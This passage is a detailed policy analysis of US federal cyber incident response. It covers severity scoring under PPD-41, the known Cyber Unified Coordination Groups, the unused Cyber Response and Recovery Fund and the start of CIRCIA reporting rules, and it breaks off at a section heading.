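Suppose intruders have reached the screens that a regional power company's engineers use to control its substations, and have stolen administrators' passwords. The company has taken one control system offline as a precaution, but customers still have power. All the weights and values below, and the cut-off of 70 for the High band, are assumptions chosen for illustration.

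| Input | Finding | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Minimal impact on a critical service | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Observed activity | Presence | 75 | 10% | 7.5 |
| Location | Level 5, critical system management | 70 | 15% | 10.5 |
| Actor | Probably a foreign state | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Information impact | Core passwords stolen | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Recoverability | Predictable with extra resources | 50 | 10% | 5 |
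| Cross-sector dependency | Hospitals, water and telephones rely on the company | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Potential impact | A regional blackout | 60 | 15% | 9 |
| **Total** | | | **100%** | **65** |

The intrusion scores 65, which puts it in the Medium band, just short of High. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other seven as they were.

| Change | New value | New score | Difference |
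|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lose power | Functional impact 100 | 77 | +12 |
| Investigators find that nobody took the passwords | Information impact 0 | 57 | −8 |
| Few other sectors rely on the company | Cross-sector dependency 20 | 58 | −7 |
| The intruders reached only the office network | Location 25 | 58.25 | −6.75 |
| A total failure would hit the whole country | Potential impact 100 | 71 | +6 |
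| The attacker could be anyone | Actor 40 | 61 | −4 |
| The intruders start to damage systems | Observed activity 100 | 67.5 | +2.5 |
| Nobody can predict the recovery time | Recoverability 75 | 67.5 | +2.5 |

A blackout raises the score most, because functional impact has the largest weight and its value is far below its maximum. In a real attack, a blackout would also mean that the intruders had moved from presence to effect, and recovery might become unpredictable. Together, these three changes would raise the score to 82.

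How the changes rank in size depends on the weights. If all eight inputs counted equally, the original score would be about 68. A blackout would then add only 7.5 points, while learning that the passwords were safe would take off 10. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides in advance whether a blackout counts for more than a stolen password, so it matters that the public demo does not contain the real settings.

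Averaging can also give an accident a lower score than a less harmful attack. Suppose a faulty software update, with no attacker involved, blacks out the same region. Functional impact is now 100, and the fault is in the critical systems, at location level 6, which is worth 85 here. The inputs for hostile activity, actor and lost data are all zero. With these values, the blackout scores about 56, nine points less than an intrusion that caused no blackout. CISA may well have chosen values that avoid this, but three of the eight inputs mainly describe an attack, so any version of the formula has to deal with the problem.

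### What a rating leads to

If CISA determines that an incident at a federal agency meets the criteria for High, it suggests that the agency designate it a major incident. The agency decides whether to do so. If it does, the incident is significant under PPD-41, but a high score does not itself create a Cyber UCG, which forms only through one of the routes in the directive.

Two of those routes leave room for judgement. Under the 2016 plan, agencies requesting a group rely on their own assessment of the incident against the schema. CISA's score can inform that assessment, but officials may know things the formula leaves out. For example, an intrusion at a power company may call for more coordination in the week of a summit with the suspected attacker's government than it would a month later.

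The grade matters more for operators on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list, because a significant incident affecting them requires a group. If the power company in the example were on that list, the agencies would have to convene at level 3 but not at level 2. Even then, the requirement would depend on the officials' joint grade rather than the score. They could rate the incident at level 3 with a score of 65 if they concluded that foreign intruders in a control room were already demonstrably harming national security.

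### The complaints about vagueness

*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from the Center for International and Security Studies at the University of Maryland (CISSM), called PPD-41 an important step towards clarifying when the federal government should get involved. But the brief criticized the directive because it neither drew important distinctions between types of cyber incident nor provided a standard method of ranking them from 0 to 5. It proposed CISSM's own analytical framework to fill the gap.

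The complaint about ranking is fair when applied to the schema, which requires officials to distinguish a "demonstrable" impact from a "significant" one but defines neither term. The scoring system partly addresses this by giving analysts the same eight inputs every time. But choosing the input values still involves vague judgments, such as whether the impact on a critical service is "minimal" or "significant". In the worked example, each 10-point change in the value assigned to that impact moves the total by two points.

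CSIS identified a different weakness in how the scoring system handles related incidents that happen at the same time. It leaves them to expert judgement, which can make ratings inconsistent. This is a serious gap, because PPD-41 expressly lets officials add up the harm from a group of incidents. Eighty attacks on small water companies might each score Low, and their average would also be Low, so officials would have to recognise for themselves that a region was running out of safe water.

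Numerical thresholds could tighten the wording. In the scheme CSIS proposed for South Korea, economic impact is high for the United States if losses exceed $157 million or the attack affects more than 72 million people. These thresholds are easy to apply once the losses are known, but that may be months after the grade was needed. They are also little help in grading the theft of a military secret, because nobody can put its cost in dollars.

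Poor early information would make any scale less reliable. CISA acknowledges that agencies may not have complete or verified facts when they report, and asks them for a best estimate, followed by updates. It also moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that first reports would arrive sooner. The first rating may therefore rest on guesses. In the public demo, a category that the user has not filled in counts as zero, and US-CERT warns that the score will be inaccurate until every category has an answer. Under the assumed settings, the power company's score would fall from 65 to 49 if the entries for the actor and the stolen information were blank because investigators had not yet reached them.

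Academic work on better measures has continued. In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting*, Conard (2024) argued that the lack of standard data collection and reporting makes it harder to respond to incidents at critical infrastructure. Conard added that mandatory reporting initiatives meant to fix this often lack clear guidelines on how to use the data.

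CISA came closest to an official reply in its draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), published for public comment that December. It wrote that the schema was never meant as a quantitative tool and offers a "qualitative baseline" for discussing how severe incidents are. It added that an incident's severity may differ between sectors, and that many sector agencies had developed their own versions of the schema since 2016. This is a reasonable defence of loose wording, since an hour without service affects a bank and a dam differently. But the variation makes it harder to compare level 3 incidents across sectors, and allowing such comparisons was one reason for having a common scale.

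The draft kept level 3 as the threshold for a significant cyber incident, but the plan would apply from level 2, so agencies could begin coordinating before an incident became significant. The agencies in the Cyber Response Group would grade incidents by consensus, instead of the three centres, and the National Security Council would decide if they disagreed. The agencies would consider the geopolitical context as well as the impact on the country, which would give them an explicit reason to depart from the formula's score.

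## The coordination groups formed since 2016 and what they achieved

The public rarely learns how officials have graded an incident, but it sometimes learns that they have formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG). Four UCGs are publicly known, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. They dealt with the SolarWinds breach, attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, the war in Ukraine, and the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone companies.

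| Group | Trigger | Start | Time since discovery | Members | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Russian espionage through network software | By 16 December 2020 | Days | FBI, CISA and ODNI (the Office of the Director of National Intelligence), helped by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 19 April 2021 |
| Microsoft Exchange | Chinese attacks through flaws in email servers | Week of 8 March 2021 | One or two weeks | The same agencies, plus private companies | 19 April 2021 |
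| Ukraine war | Possible effects of the war inside the United States | Uncertain | No single discovery | Not public | Not public |
| Salt Typhoon | Chinese espionage in telephone networks | 8 October 2024 | One to five weeks | At least the FBI, CISA and ODNI | No known announcement |

The true number is probably higher, because nobody has to announce a group or report it to Congress. In December 2020, CyberScoop's *White House activates cyber emergency response under Obama-era directive* cited a source familiar with the process, who said that the first Trump administration had used such groups on multiple occasions since January 2017 and that officials seldom acknowledged them. The claim rests on one anonymous source who named no incidents, but it is plausible given how little PPD-41 requires officials to disclose.

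There is no public evidence that the Obama administration formed a Cyber UCG. Obama signed PPD-41 with less than six months left in office, and none of the four known groups dates from that period. Agencies did have occasion to use the directive then, during the Russian hacking campaign around the 2016 election. Some accounts say the administration invoked it several times. They may well be right if they mean that agencies followed its division of labour, which applies to every cyber incident, whether or not a group is formed.

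Three of the four known groups dealt with espionage by a foreign state, and the fourth dealt with a foreign war. None dealt with criminal ransomware or an accident. The unannounced groups may have dealt with other kinds of incidents.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's updates, so customers installed it themselves. The intruders had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, and the US government did not notice. FireEye, a security company, found the operation in December 2020 after the same hackers broke into its systems.

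The agencies moved quickly once they knew about the incident. CyberScoop reported that the Cyber Response Group met on Monday, 14 December, to share technical evidence, work out who might be affected and decide which agency would lead each part of the response. By Wednesday, 16 December, the agencies had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG).

It is not clear who created the group. In CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, issued that day, the FBI, CISA and ODNI wrote that they had formed it themselves under PPD-41. Three weeks later, in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), they credited the staff of the National Security Council, acting on behalf of President Trump, with forming it. The council's staff is not one of the White House committees that can order a group to be formed. The difference had no practical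 effect here, but it suggests that officials paid little attention to which route they were using.

The January statement also identified the attacker as probably Russian. The group's most useful achievement was to narrow the list of victims. The hackers could have exploited up to 16,800 organisations outside government. Investigators cut that to fewer than 100, according to the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), and could then concentrate on the organisations the hackers had actually targeted. The White House attributed this to the FBI and Justice Department's legal powers and relationships with industry. Both agencies would have had those without a Cyber UCG, so it is hard to say how much the group itself contributed.

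The White House ended the SolarWinds and Exchange groups on 19 April 2021, because far more organisations had installed patches and there were fewer victims. Agencies were to handle the remaining work through their standard procedures. CISA and some of the affected agencies were still responding to SolarWinds in January 2022.

### Microsoft Exchange

In early March 2021, while the SolarWinds coordination group was still at work, Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The flaws let outsiders connect to a server, gain greater privileges and install a "web shell", a small program for controlling the server remotely. Patching closed the flaws but did not remove web shells, so an organisation that had installed every update could still have an intruder in its email.

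The National Security Council set up a second group the following week. When its leaders met on 15 March, private companies attended for the first time (Psaki and Neuberger, 2021, *Statements by Press Secretary Jen Psaki Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber*). The White House had invited companies with specific knowledge of the attacks. They discussed with the agencies how many servers were still unpatched, what the attackers were doing and how to track the incident.

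Small businesses were the hardest victims to help because many had nobody who could carry out a complicated repair. The White House asked Microsoft for something simpler, and Microsoft released a one-click tool that applied a temporary fix. CISA also devised a way to track how many exposed servers remained.

No agency had to order Microsoft to act, but the case suited a voluntary approach unusually well because one company made the faulty product, could fix it for everyone and had strong reasons to want the attacks to stop.

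The group's measure of progress, the number of servers patched, was less satisfactory because attackers could still have access through web shells they had installed earlier. When it closed the group, the White House also cited a reduction in victims, which is better evidence.

Six days earlier, Microsoft had issued patches for a new set of critical Exchange flaws, and the White House ordered federal agencies to install them immediately. Neuberger (2021) wrote in *Statement from Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber Emerging Technologies Anne Neuberger* that officials would build on the existing group's methods if the flaws became a major incident. PPD-41 would have let officials treat the flaws as a cyber incident at once, but they preferred to wait for signs of an attack.

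### Ukraine and Salt Typhoon

The Ukraine group is the least documented of the four. According to the Congressional Research Service, its purpose was domestic preparation for the war and response to its effects. The Service dates the group to 2023, which is surprising because Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Preparation also does not fit neatly under PPD-41, since a war that might lead to attacks on American networks is not itself a significant cyber incident. Officials seem to have found the structure useful enough to apply it beyond its original purpose.

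The origins of the Salt Typhoon group are much clearer. Microsoft discovered some of the intrusions in September 2024. Nakashima, in *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack*, reported that deputy secretaries of the main agencies met at the White House in October to set up the group. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gave the date as 8 October. The group was meant to give every agency a consistent view of what the FBI, CISA and ODNI were doing.

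By then the hackers had breached AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and several other companies. They may also have reached the systems that handle court-approved wiretaps, which could show a foreign intelligence service whom the US government was watching. Nobody knew how the hackers had got in, which made them difficult to remove.

Two months later, in December, Neuberger told reporters that the hackers had breached eight US telecommunications companies, along with others abroad, and were still inside the systems, The Record reported. In January 2025 the government sanctioned a Chinese individual and a Chinese company over their alleged role.

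The group does not deserve all the blame for this. The companies owned the networks, and a Cyber UCG cannot order a company to replace equipment or shut down a service. The Exchange response had also been manageable because one supplier could patch a known set of flaws, which was not the case with Salt Typhoon. But the federal government was poorly prepared for an emergency in the communications sector. CISA was both the lead for asset response and the sector agency for communications, and the Congressional Research Service found that the sector's response framework was nearly ten years old. The framework still gave responsibilities to organisations that no longer existed.

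### The Government Accountability Office's review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the SolarWinds and Exchange responses in *Cybersecurity* (January 2022). Its staff read the agencies' response plans, guidance, joint statements and press releases. They also analysed affected agencies' incident reports and later reviews, and interviewed officials.

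The agencies told GAO that the groups had made the response more efficient by working with companies, and had improved coordination among agencies and with the private sector by providing a central forum. They also said that companies had played a larger part in the Exchange group than in earlier groups. That implies some private involvement before March 2021, so the White House's "first time" may apply only to meetings of the group's leaders.

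The agencies also reported that sharing information among themselves was often slow and difficult, and that they had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. If an agency had not kept records of activity on its network, nobody could reconstruct what the hackers had done there.

The complaint about sharing is more damaging to PPD-41 because one of a Cyber UCG's six tasks is to help members share information quickly. A meeting can put the right officials in contact, but it can't make their computer systems compatible or change the rules on who may see classified material. The data problem arose before either group existed. GAO thought a recent executive order could help with both problems if agencies carried it out effectively.

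GAO's method suited its purpose of describing the response and collecting lessons, but it did not test whether the agencies would have done worse without a Cyber UCG. Much of the favourable evidence came from agencies that had taken part. Both incidents involved foreign spies and widely used software, so the findings are a weak guide to how such a group would handle a blackout or an unintended failure.

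### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The internal review that follows each Cyber UCG goes only to other officials. In May 2021 President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate more widely, roughly as the National Transportation Safety Board does after plane crashes. The new board's members came from government and industry, and were to examine the incident, related activity and the agencies' response.

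The board was supposed to convene whenever officials formed a Cyber UCG, and Biden ordered it to begin with SolarWinds. It never reviewed that breach or the 2021 Exchange attacks. Its first report covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, for which no Cyber UCG is publicly known. The latest report the Congressional Research Service listed in January 2025 covered a 2023 breach of Microsoft's online email service.

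News reports said the board would examine Salt Typhoon too, but DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, before they could finish. So none of the four known groups led to a published investigation by the board. Outsiders have to judge the groups mainly from GAO's review and the White House's own statements.

### Large events with no publicly known group

The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted hospitals in Britain. A month later, NotPetya destroyed data at companies including the shipping line Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. DHS published technical warnings about both, and the White House homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, spoke for the government on WannaCry. According to CyberScoop's source, officials were using Cyber UCGs without announcing them at the time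 of both attacks. They may have formed one for either attack, but the public record does not show whether they did.

Colonial Pipeline is the most puzzling case. In May 2021, less than three weeks after the White House closed the SolarWinds and Exchange groups, a ransomware attack led the company to shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Petrol stations ran dry, and the harm to the economy was plain. The White House convened a group of agencies led by the Department of Energy, and the Department of Transportation relaxed the limits on drivers' hours so that lorries could deliver more fuel.

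This made sense because the immediate problem was a fuel shortage, which cyber specialists could not relieve. But if Colonial was on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list of infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic, the agencies had to form a Cyber UCG as well. DHS does not publish the list, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the agencies formed one.

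The Service was equally unsure about the Log4j vulnerability in December 2021 and the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. For Log4j, CISA ordered federal agencies to act and worked with technology companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry. After the Change Healthcare attack, the Department of Health and Human Services arranged advance payments for hospitals and doctors that could not collect what insurers owed them.

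On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The event fits PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, and the harm was easy to demonstrate, but no Cyber UCG is publicly known to have been formed. CISA passed on CrowdStrike's repair instructions and warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion. A joint group would have had little to decide, because CrowdStrike had identified the fault and withdrawn the update within hours.

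Officials thus had sensible alternatives in several of these cases, but that does not fully answer the Congressional Research Service's criticism that the criteria for forming a group are "equivocal and inconsistently applied". An official would struggle to explain from PPD-41 why the Exchange attacks needed a Cyber UCG and a fuel shortage apparently did not. The Service suggested that Congress could put the groups into law and specify who runs them, who takes part and when they begin and end. Congress could also leave them to the National Security Council, as it does now.

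### The 2024 draft of the response plan

CISA's December 2024 draft of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan would have addressed some of that criticism. It divided the work into a detection phase, in which agencies confirm an incident and judge its severity, and a response phase, in which they contain it, expel the intruders, restore systems and pursue those responsible. The draft listed the main decisions in each phase and who would make them.

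| Decision | Who would make it | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the incident? | Cyber Response Group agencies by consensus, or the National Security Council if they disagree | National impact, intelligence, geopolitical context, advice from sector agencies |
| Should CISA convene companies and other organisations? | CISA, with others working on the incident | How many organisations it involves and how critical they are |
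| Is a Cyber UCG needed? | The National Security Council, the Cyber Response Group, two or more of its agencies, or the Secretary of Homeland Security for listed operators | Severity, scale, complexity and the number of agencies involved |
| When should the response end? | The lead agencies together, or the Cyber UCG if there is one | Whether the measures worked, the full scope of the incident and the condition of the responders |

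The first row would fill the gap that PPD-41 leaves over who decides whether an incident is significant. The draft's criteria for forming a Cyber UCG were much less precise, because they listed factors to consider but set no thresholds. Officials would know to count the agencies involved, but not how many were enough. An incident at level 3 or above "may" lead to a group. Even the mandatory route became less automatic, since the Secretary would make a determination rather than only keep the list.

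Private companies would also have had a smaller role than the Exchange response might suggest. CISA wrote that bodies outside the federal government could join a Cyber UCG "in limited circumstances". CISA would instead bring companies together mainly through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. This would protect sensitive discussions among agencies, but it might separate the officials making decisions from the people who could carry out the repairs.

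The plan would cover only the cyber part of an emergency. Agencies would generally manage any physical damage through a separate coordination group.

CISA was supposed to finish the update by the end of 2024, but it labelled the December version a draft for public comment. There is no sign that it had issued a final version by early December 2026, so the 2016 plan appears to be still in use.

### The review of PPD-41

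Something similar has happened to the directive itself. According to PYMNTS's *White House Prepares Overhaul of U.S. Cyber Rules* (2025), the review that Nextgov/FCW reported in late 2025 was also to cover a classified policy on how officials authorise cyber operations. That account relied on the same anonymous sources, so it does not independently confirm the plan. A spokesperson for the National Cyber Director declined to discuss decisions the administration had not yet made.

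The cybersecurity strategy of March 2026 did not settle the matter. According to Axios, it was seven pages long and left specific directives to a later implementation plan. The administration went further on offensive operations, and in August President Trump authorised government-directed cyber operations against transnational groups, with private companies taking part (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). These operations might disrupt an attacker, but they do not change who convenes the agencies when an American hospital or power company is attacked.

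The White House had published no replacement by early December 2026, so the directive seems to remain in force as Obama signed it. Agencies have to apply it knowing that the White House may still rewrite it.

### The outages of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, a communications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration to halt takeoffs nationwide. Within days, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed worldwide and several large banks had outages. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that the NSA's classified communications network also had outages. The failures came so close together that many people suspected an attack.

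Officials rejected that explanation at a House hearing on 18 November. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called the incidents "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", and said this was based on what the government knew that day (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Officials specifically mentioned routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

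No Cyber UCG is publicly known to have been formed for any of these outages. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told the hearing that "the whole of government went to work" on the aviation failure, including every cabinet member with jurisdiction. More than 4,000 planes landed without incident. Mullin was defending the administration's record, and the safe landings depended heavily on pilots and air traffic controllers. Still, agencies evidently worked together on the aviation failure, whether or not they used PPD-41.

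PPD-41 would have allowed officials to form a coordination group. A network failure that stops flights nationwide makes systems unavailable and causes demonstrable economic harm, so they could reasonably have called it a significant cyber incident. The automatic route for federal victims probably did not apply, because it depends on the "major incident" rules under the federal information security statute. That statute covers threats to systems "without lawful authority", and an outage that technicians cause during authorised maintenance would not normally meet that condition.

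Whether the outages were connected also mattered. If one faulty update had caused them all, officials might have added up the harm. Once they concluded that the causes were separate, they had to judge each outage by itself. They could not have known this on the first day, when an attack and a coincidence would have looked much alike. A joint group would have been most useful then, to compare evidence from the airlines' regulator, Microsoft, the banks and the NSA.

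Similar outages may become more common. Geller (2026) warned in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that AI keeps finding serious flaws in software while businesses struggle to upgrade ageing systems. Each flaw needs a patch, and each patch to an old system could break something.

In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Modernisation could make failures rarer, but if agencies never formed a Cyber UCG, the annex does not require them to review how they coordinated in November. Congress would have to ask for that review.

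## The 2021 statute: a formal declaration with money attached

A Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) has no money of its own, so each agency has to cover its own costs from the budget Congress approved for its ordinary work. Congress tried to fix this with the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, which became law on 15 November 2021 as part of an infrastructure package. The Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a significant incident and draw on a dedicated fund.

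The proposal came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to recommend cyber policy. The commission wanted the executive branch to be able to declare a "cyber state of distress", according to Potomac Officers Club's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Wants to Unlock Cyber Response, Recovery Fund*. Its co-chair, Representative Mike Gallagher, argued that this would give state, local and tribal governments federal expertise and resources that they could not then get. He also thought the proposed response and recovery fund would help because nobody could count on being repaid for emergency work.

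Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced the bill on 22 April 2021, three days after the White House closed the SolarWinds and Exchange groups. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, backed it at a hearing on 11 May, while Colonial's pipeline was still shut. He wanted to hire more contractors for CISA's response teams, develop new tools for them and reimburse agencies such as the military's Cyber Command for their help, according to FCW's *CISA's Wales backs new response, recovery fund* (2021). A year after the bill became law, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs argued in *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* (2022) that DHS and CISA had given victims advice but needed more authority and resources.

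### How a declaration works

Before declaring a significant incident, the Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, who has no veto, and then make two findings. The first is that a specific significant incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently. A general rise in danger is not enough, so the Secretary could not have declared an incident just to prepare for the domestic effects of the war in Ukraine. The second is that resources outside the fund are probably insufficient for an effective response. Even if both are true, the Secretary may choose not to make a declaration.

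The Secretary must personally decide whether to make or renew a declaration and cannot delegate that decision to the director of CISA, who is likely to know more about the incident. This rule may slow decisions, since the Secretary also runs border security and disaster relief, but it makes clear who is responsible.

It also produces a single decision about the whole incident, whereas each federal agency decides for itself whether it has suffered a "major incident". At the May 2021 hearing, FCW reported, Commerce said it had told Congress that the SolarWinds breach was a major incident for the department, while Health and Human Services said it had concluded, after checking with CISA, that it had not suffered one.

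After making a declaration, the Secretary has these duties under the U.S. Code:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Notify the National Cyber Director and the relevant committees of Congress |
| Within 72 hours | Publish the declaration in the Federal Register, without naming any affected person or private company |
| By day 120 | Renew the declaration or let it lapse. The Secretary can also end it early, and there is no limit on renewals |
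| Within 180 days | Report to Congress on what happened and how DHS used the money |

The immediate notice must cover the expected length of the declaration, the effects of the incident, who is affected and, if known, who caused it. It must also justify the finding that other resources are insufficient. The later report must account for the spending and assess whether the declaration and the money helped. Both must be unclassified, although the Secretary may add a classified annex. Congress therefore gets much more information than it does after a Cyber UCG, whose review goes only to other officials. PolicyRisk's *§677d Notification and Reporting*, a copy of the law updated on 22 September 2026, still contains these duties.

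A declaration makes CISA's director responsible for coordinating the asset response of every federal agency. The director also coordinates with companies, state and local governments and the police, but cannot give them orders. The FBI keeps control of its investigation. Congress described the law's purpose in the U.S. Code as "voluntary assistance" to victims outside the federal government, so a company can refuse the help. DHS already leads asset response under PPD-41, so the main practical change is that CISA can spend more.

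### A similar definition with narrower limits

The statute's definition of a "significant incident" looks almost the same as PPD-41's definition of a "significant cyber incident". The differences come mostly from other laws the statute refers to.

| | PPD-41 | 2021 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | "Likely to result in demonstrable harm" | "Results, or is likely to result, in demonstrable harm" |
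| Interests protected | Six, from national security to public health and safety | The same six |
| Underlying event | An event that endangers systems, data or the infrastructure they control, whether or not anyone intended it | An occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks or threatens to break a law or security policy |
| Excluded systems | None | National security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems |

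The third row matters most. Congress took the definition of "incident" from the federal information security statute, including the condition "without lawful authority". CrowdStrike was authorised to send its faulty July 2024 update, so the Secretary would have struggled to declare the resulting failure a significant incident, even though it fitted PPD-41's definition. DHS's lawyers might have argued that someone at CrowdStrike had broken a security policy, but that would have been a weak basis for a national declaration. The same condition could exclude some AI events.

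The excluded systems are those that DHS does not normally protect. The statute excludes national security systems, which include military command networks and networks that carry classified intelligence. It also excludes systems run by or for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency if a breach would have a debilitating effect on that body's mission. Even if an attack had caused the November 2026 outages on the NSA's classified network, the Secretary could not have declared a significant incident over them.

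However, when several incidents are related, the exclusion applies only to those on the excluded systems. If the same intruders entered a military command network and the Treasury's email, the Secretary could still make a declaration for the Treasury incident.

### What the fund can pay for

The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund can pay for:

- CISA's work in coordinating the response during a declaration;
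- technical help for public and private victims, such as containing the incident, analysing malicious code, searching for intruders and fixing weaknesses;
- grants and cooperative agreements, for example to replace or improve hardware and software or to hire technical contractors;
- preparations, such as standby contracts with security companies that could start work as soon as the Secretary made a declaration.

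DHS can pay for preparations before any declaration. CISA may provide technical help free or ask the recipient to repay the cost. Anyone who receives money must report exactly how they used it, and the money must add to other government funding, not replace it. The examples in the statute are all technical and do not include compensation for lost income, which many victims of a long outage would need most.

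In the hypothetical ransomware attack on a hospital software supplier, a declaration might have allowed the government to use the fund to pay contractors to check all 200 hospitals for intruders. At an assumed $150,000 per hospital, that would cost $30 million, more than Congress put into the fund in any one year.

As a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021* (2022) authorised $20 million for fiscal year 2022 alone. The final law authorised $20 million for each fiscal year from 2022 to 2028, a total of $140 million. Authorisation only permits Congress to provide money; the amount it appropriated was $100 million over five years, a figure also given in the National Governors Association's *Opportunities For Cybersecurity Investment In The Bipartisan Infrastructure Investment And Jobs Act*. The DHS inspector general receives $50,000 of each $20 million instalment for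 oversight, which leaves $99.75 million for the fund over the five years.

These powers are narrower than those under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. When the President declares a major disaster, usually at a governor's request, the government can direct any federal agency to help, pay most of the cost of rebuilding public facilities, and give households money for housing and other needs. A declaration of a significant incident allows none of this. The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $28.4 billion for the Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for Stafford Act aid, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. That is about 350 times what the cyber fund held at the end of fiscal year 2025.

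### The record of use

No declaration of a significant incident is publicly known, and the fund's accounts make it very unlikely that any Secretary made one before October 2025. The fund began fiscal year 2025 with $60 million, according to the White House's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a chapter of the President's budget. That equals the first three instalments, so DHS had apparently spent nothing by then. The fund received another $20 million during the year, DHS committed none of it, and the year-end balance was $80 million.

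The budget office's spending approvals are consistent with this. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), from a website that republishes these approvals, shows that the whole 2022 instalment was carried forward on 30 September 2025. OpenOMB shows the same for the 2023 and 2024 instalments.

The accounts are indirect evidence of whether a Secretary has declared an incident. In theory, a Secretary could have declared one and spent nothing, but only after finding that CISA probably needed the money. Spending wouldn't prove a declaration either, because DHS can pay for standby contracts without one.

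This makes fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, harder to interpret. In April the White House estimated that DHS would commit $20 million from the fund that year, all of it for outside advice and assistance. That sum equals one instalment, so it may be a placeholder rather than planned spending.

Meeting PPD-41's definition of a significant cyber incident is not enough to make the fund available, though some descriptions suggest it is. The government's 2024 survey of national cybersecurity, reproduced in Cyber Policy Portal's *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024), described the fund as money CISA can use "in the event of a significant cyber incident". When the Salt Typhoon intrusions led to a Cyber UCG in October 2024, the fund held about $60 million and had just become due for another $20 million, but none of it went to the response.

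### Why nobody seems to have used it

No official is known to have explained publicly why the fund has gone unused. The budget office does not seem to have blocked its use, at least recently. Its approvals for the 2025 and 2026 instalments make the full amounts available and require only that CISA send the White House copies of its notices and reports to Congress.

The most convincing explanation is that the Secretary would struggle to show that other resources were insufficient. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. CISA committed about $1.1 billion to cybersecurity from its main operating account in fiscal year 2025, about 14 times what was in the fund. White House figures show that in the same year, $110 million of that account expired uncommitted and $124 million of its appropriation went to another account. An agency doesn't know in March how much it will have left in September,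 and some of the leftover money may have been tied to other purposes. Still, a Secretary would have had trouble telling Congress that CISA could not afford to respond to an incident.

The fund may also be a poor match for what victims need. After the Change Healthcare attack, hospitals and doctors were short of cash, and technical help from CISA could not have covered their payrolls. Large telephone companies can usually afford their own security specialists. This explanation fits the incidents, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced a Secretary's decision.

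Some victims may not want CISA's help. Wales told senators in May 2021 that the FBI had brought CISA into the Colonial investigation and that the company probably would not have contacted CISA on its own, FCW reported. This is weak evidence because it concerns only one company and the attack came before the law. But the fund can only help victims who accept assistance, and a declaration does not make them ask for it.

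Political concerns may also have discouraged declarations. A declaration is a public statement by a cabinet member that the country has suffered serious harm, or is about to, and that the government lacks the means to deal with it. A Secretary has an obvious reason to avoid making such a statement, but there is no evidence that any Secretary has refused for this reason.

Under the U.S. Code, the power to declare a significant incident expires on 15 November 2028. The money already in the fund expires on 30 September that year, so for the last six weeks the Secretary could declare an incident but would have no money in the fund unless Congress provided more. The White House requested no new money for the fund in its 2027 budget.

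## CIRCIA: which incidents companies must report

Agencies have to know about an incident before they can judge it significant or ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to declare it significant. Neither PPD-41 nor the 2021 statute requires companies to report attacks. The government learned of the SolarWinds breach only because the private company FireEye found it, and CISA heard about Colonial Pipeline from the FBI. In December 2021 a Senate committee complained that no single agency could see all the cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure from day to day. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) cites that complaint as a reason for CIRCIA.

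CIRCIA, signed on 15 March 2022, makes reporting compulsory but leaves CISA to decide, by rule, which organisations must report and which incidents count. CISA published its proposed rule on 4 April 2024. No final rule is in force yet, so most of the details below could change.

### What Congress required

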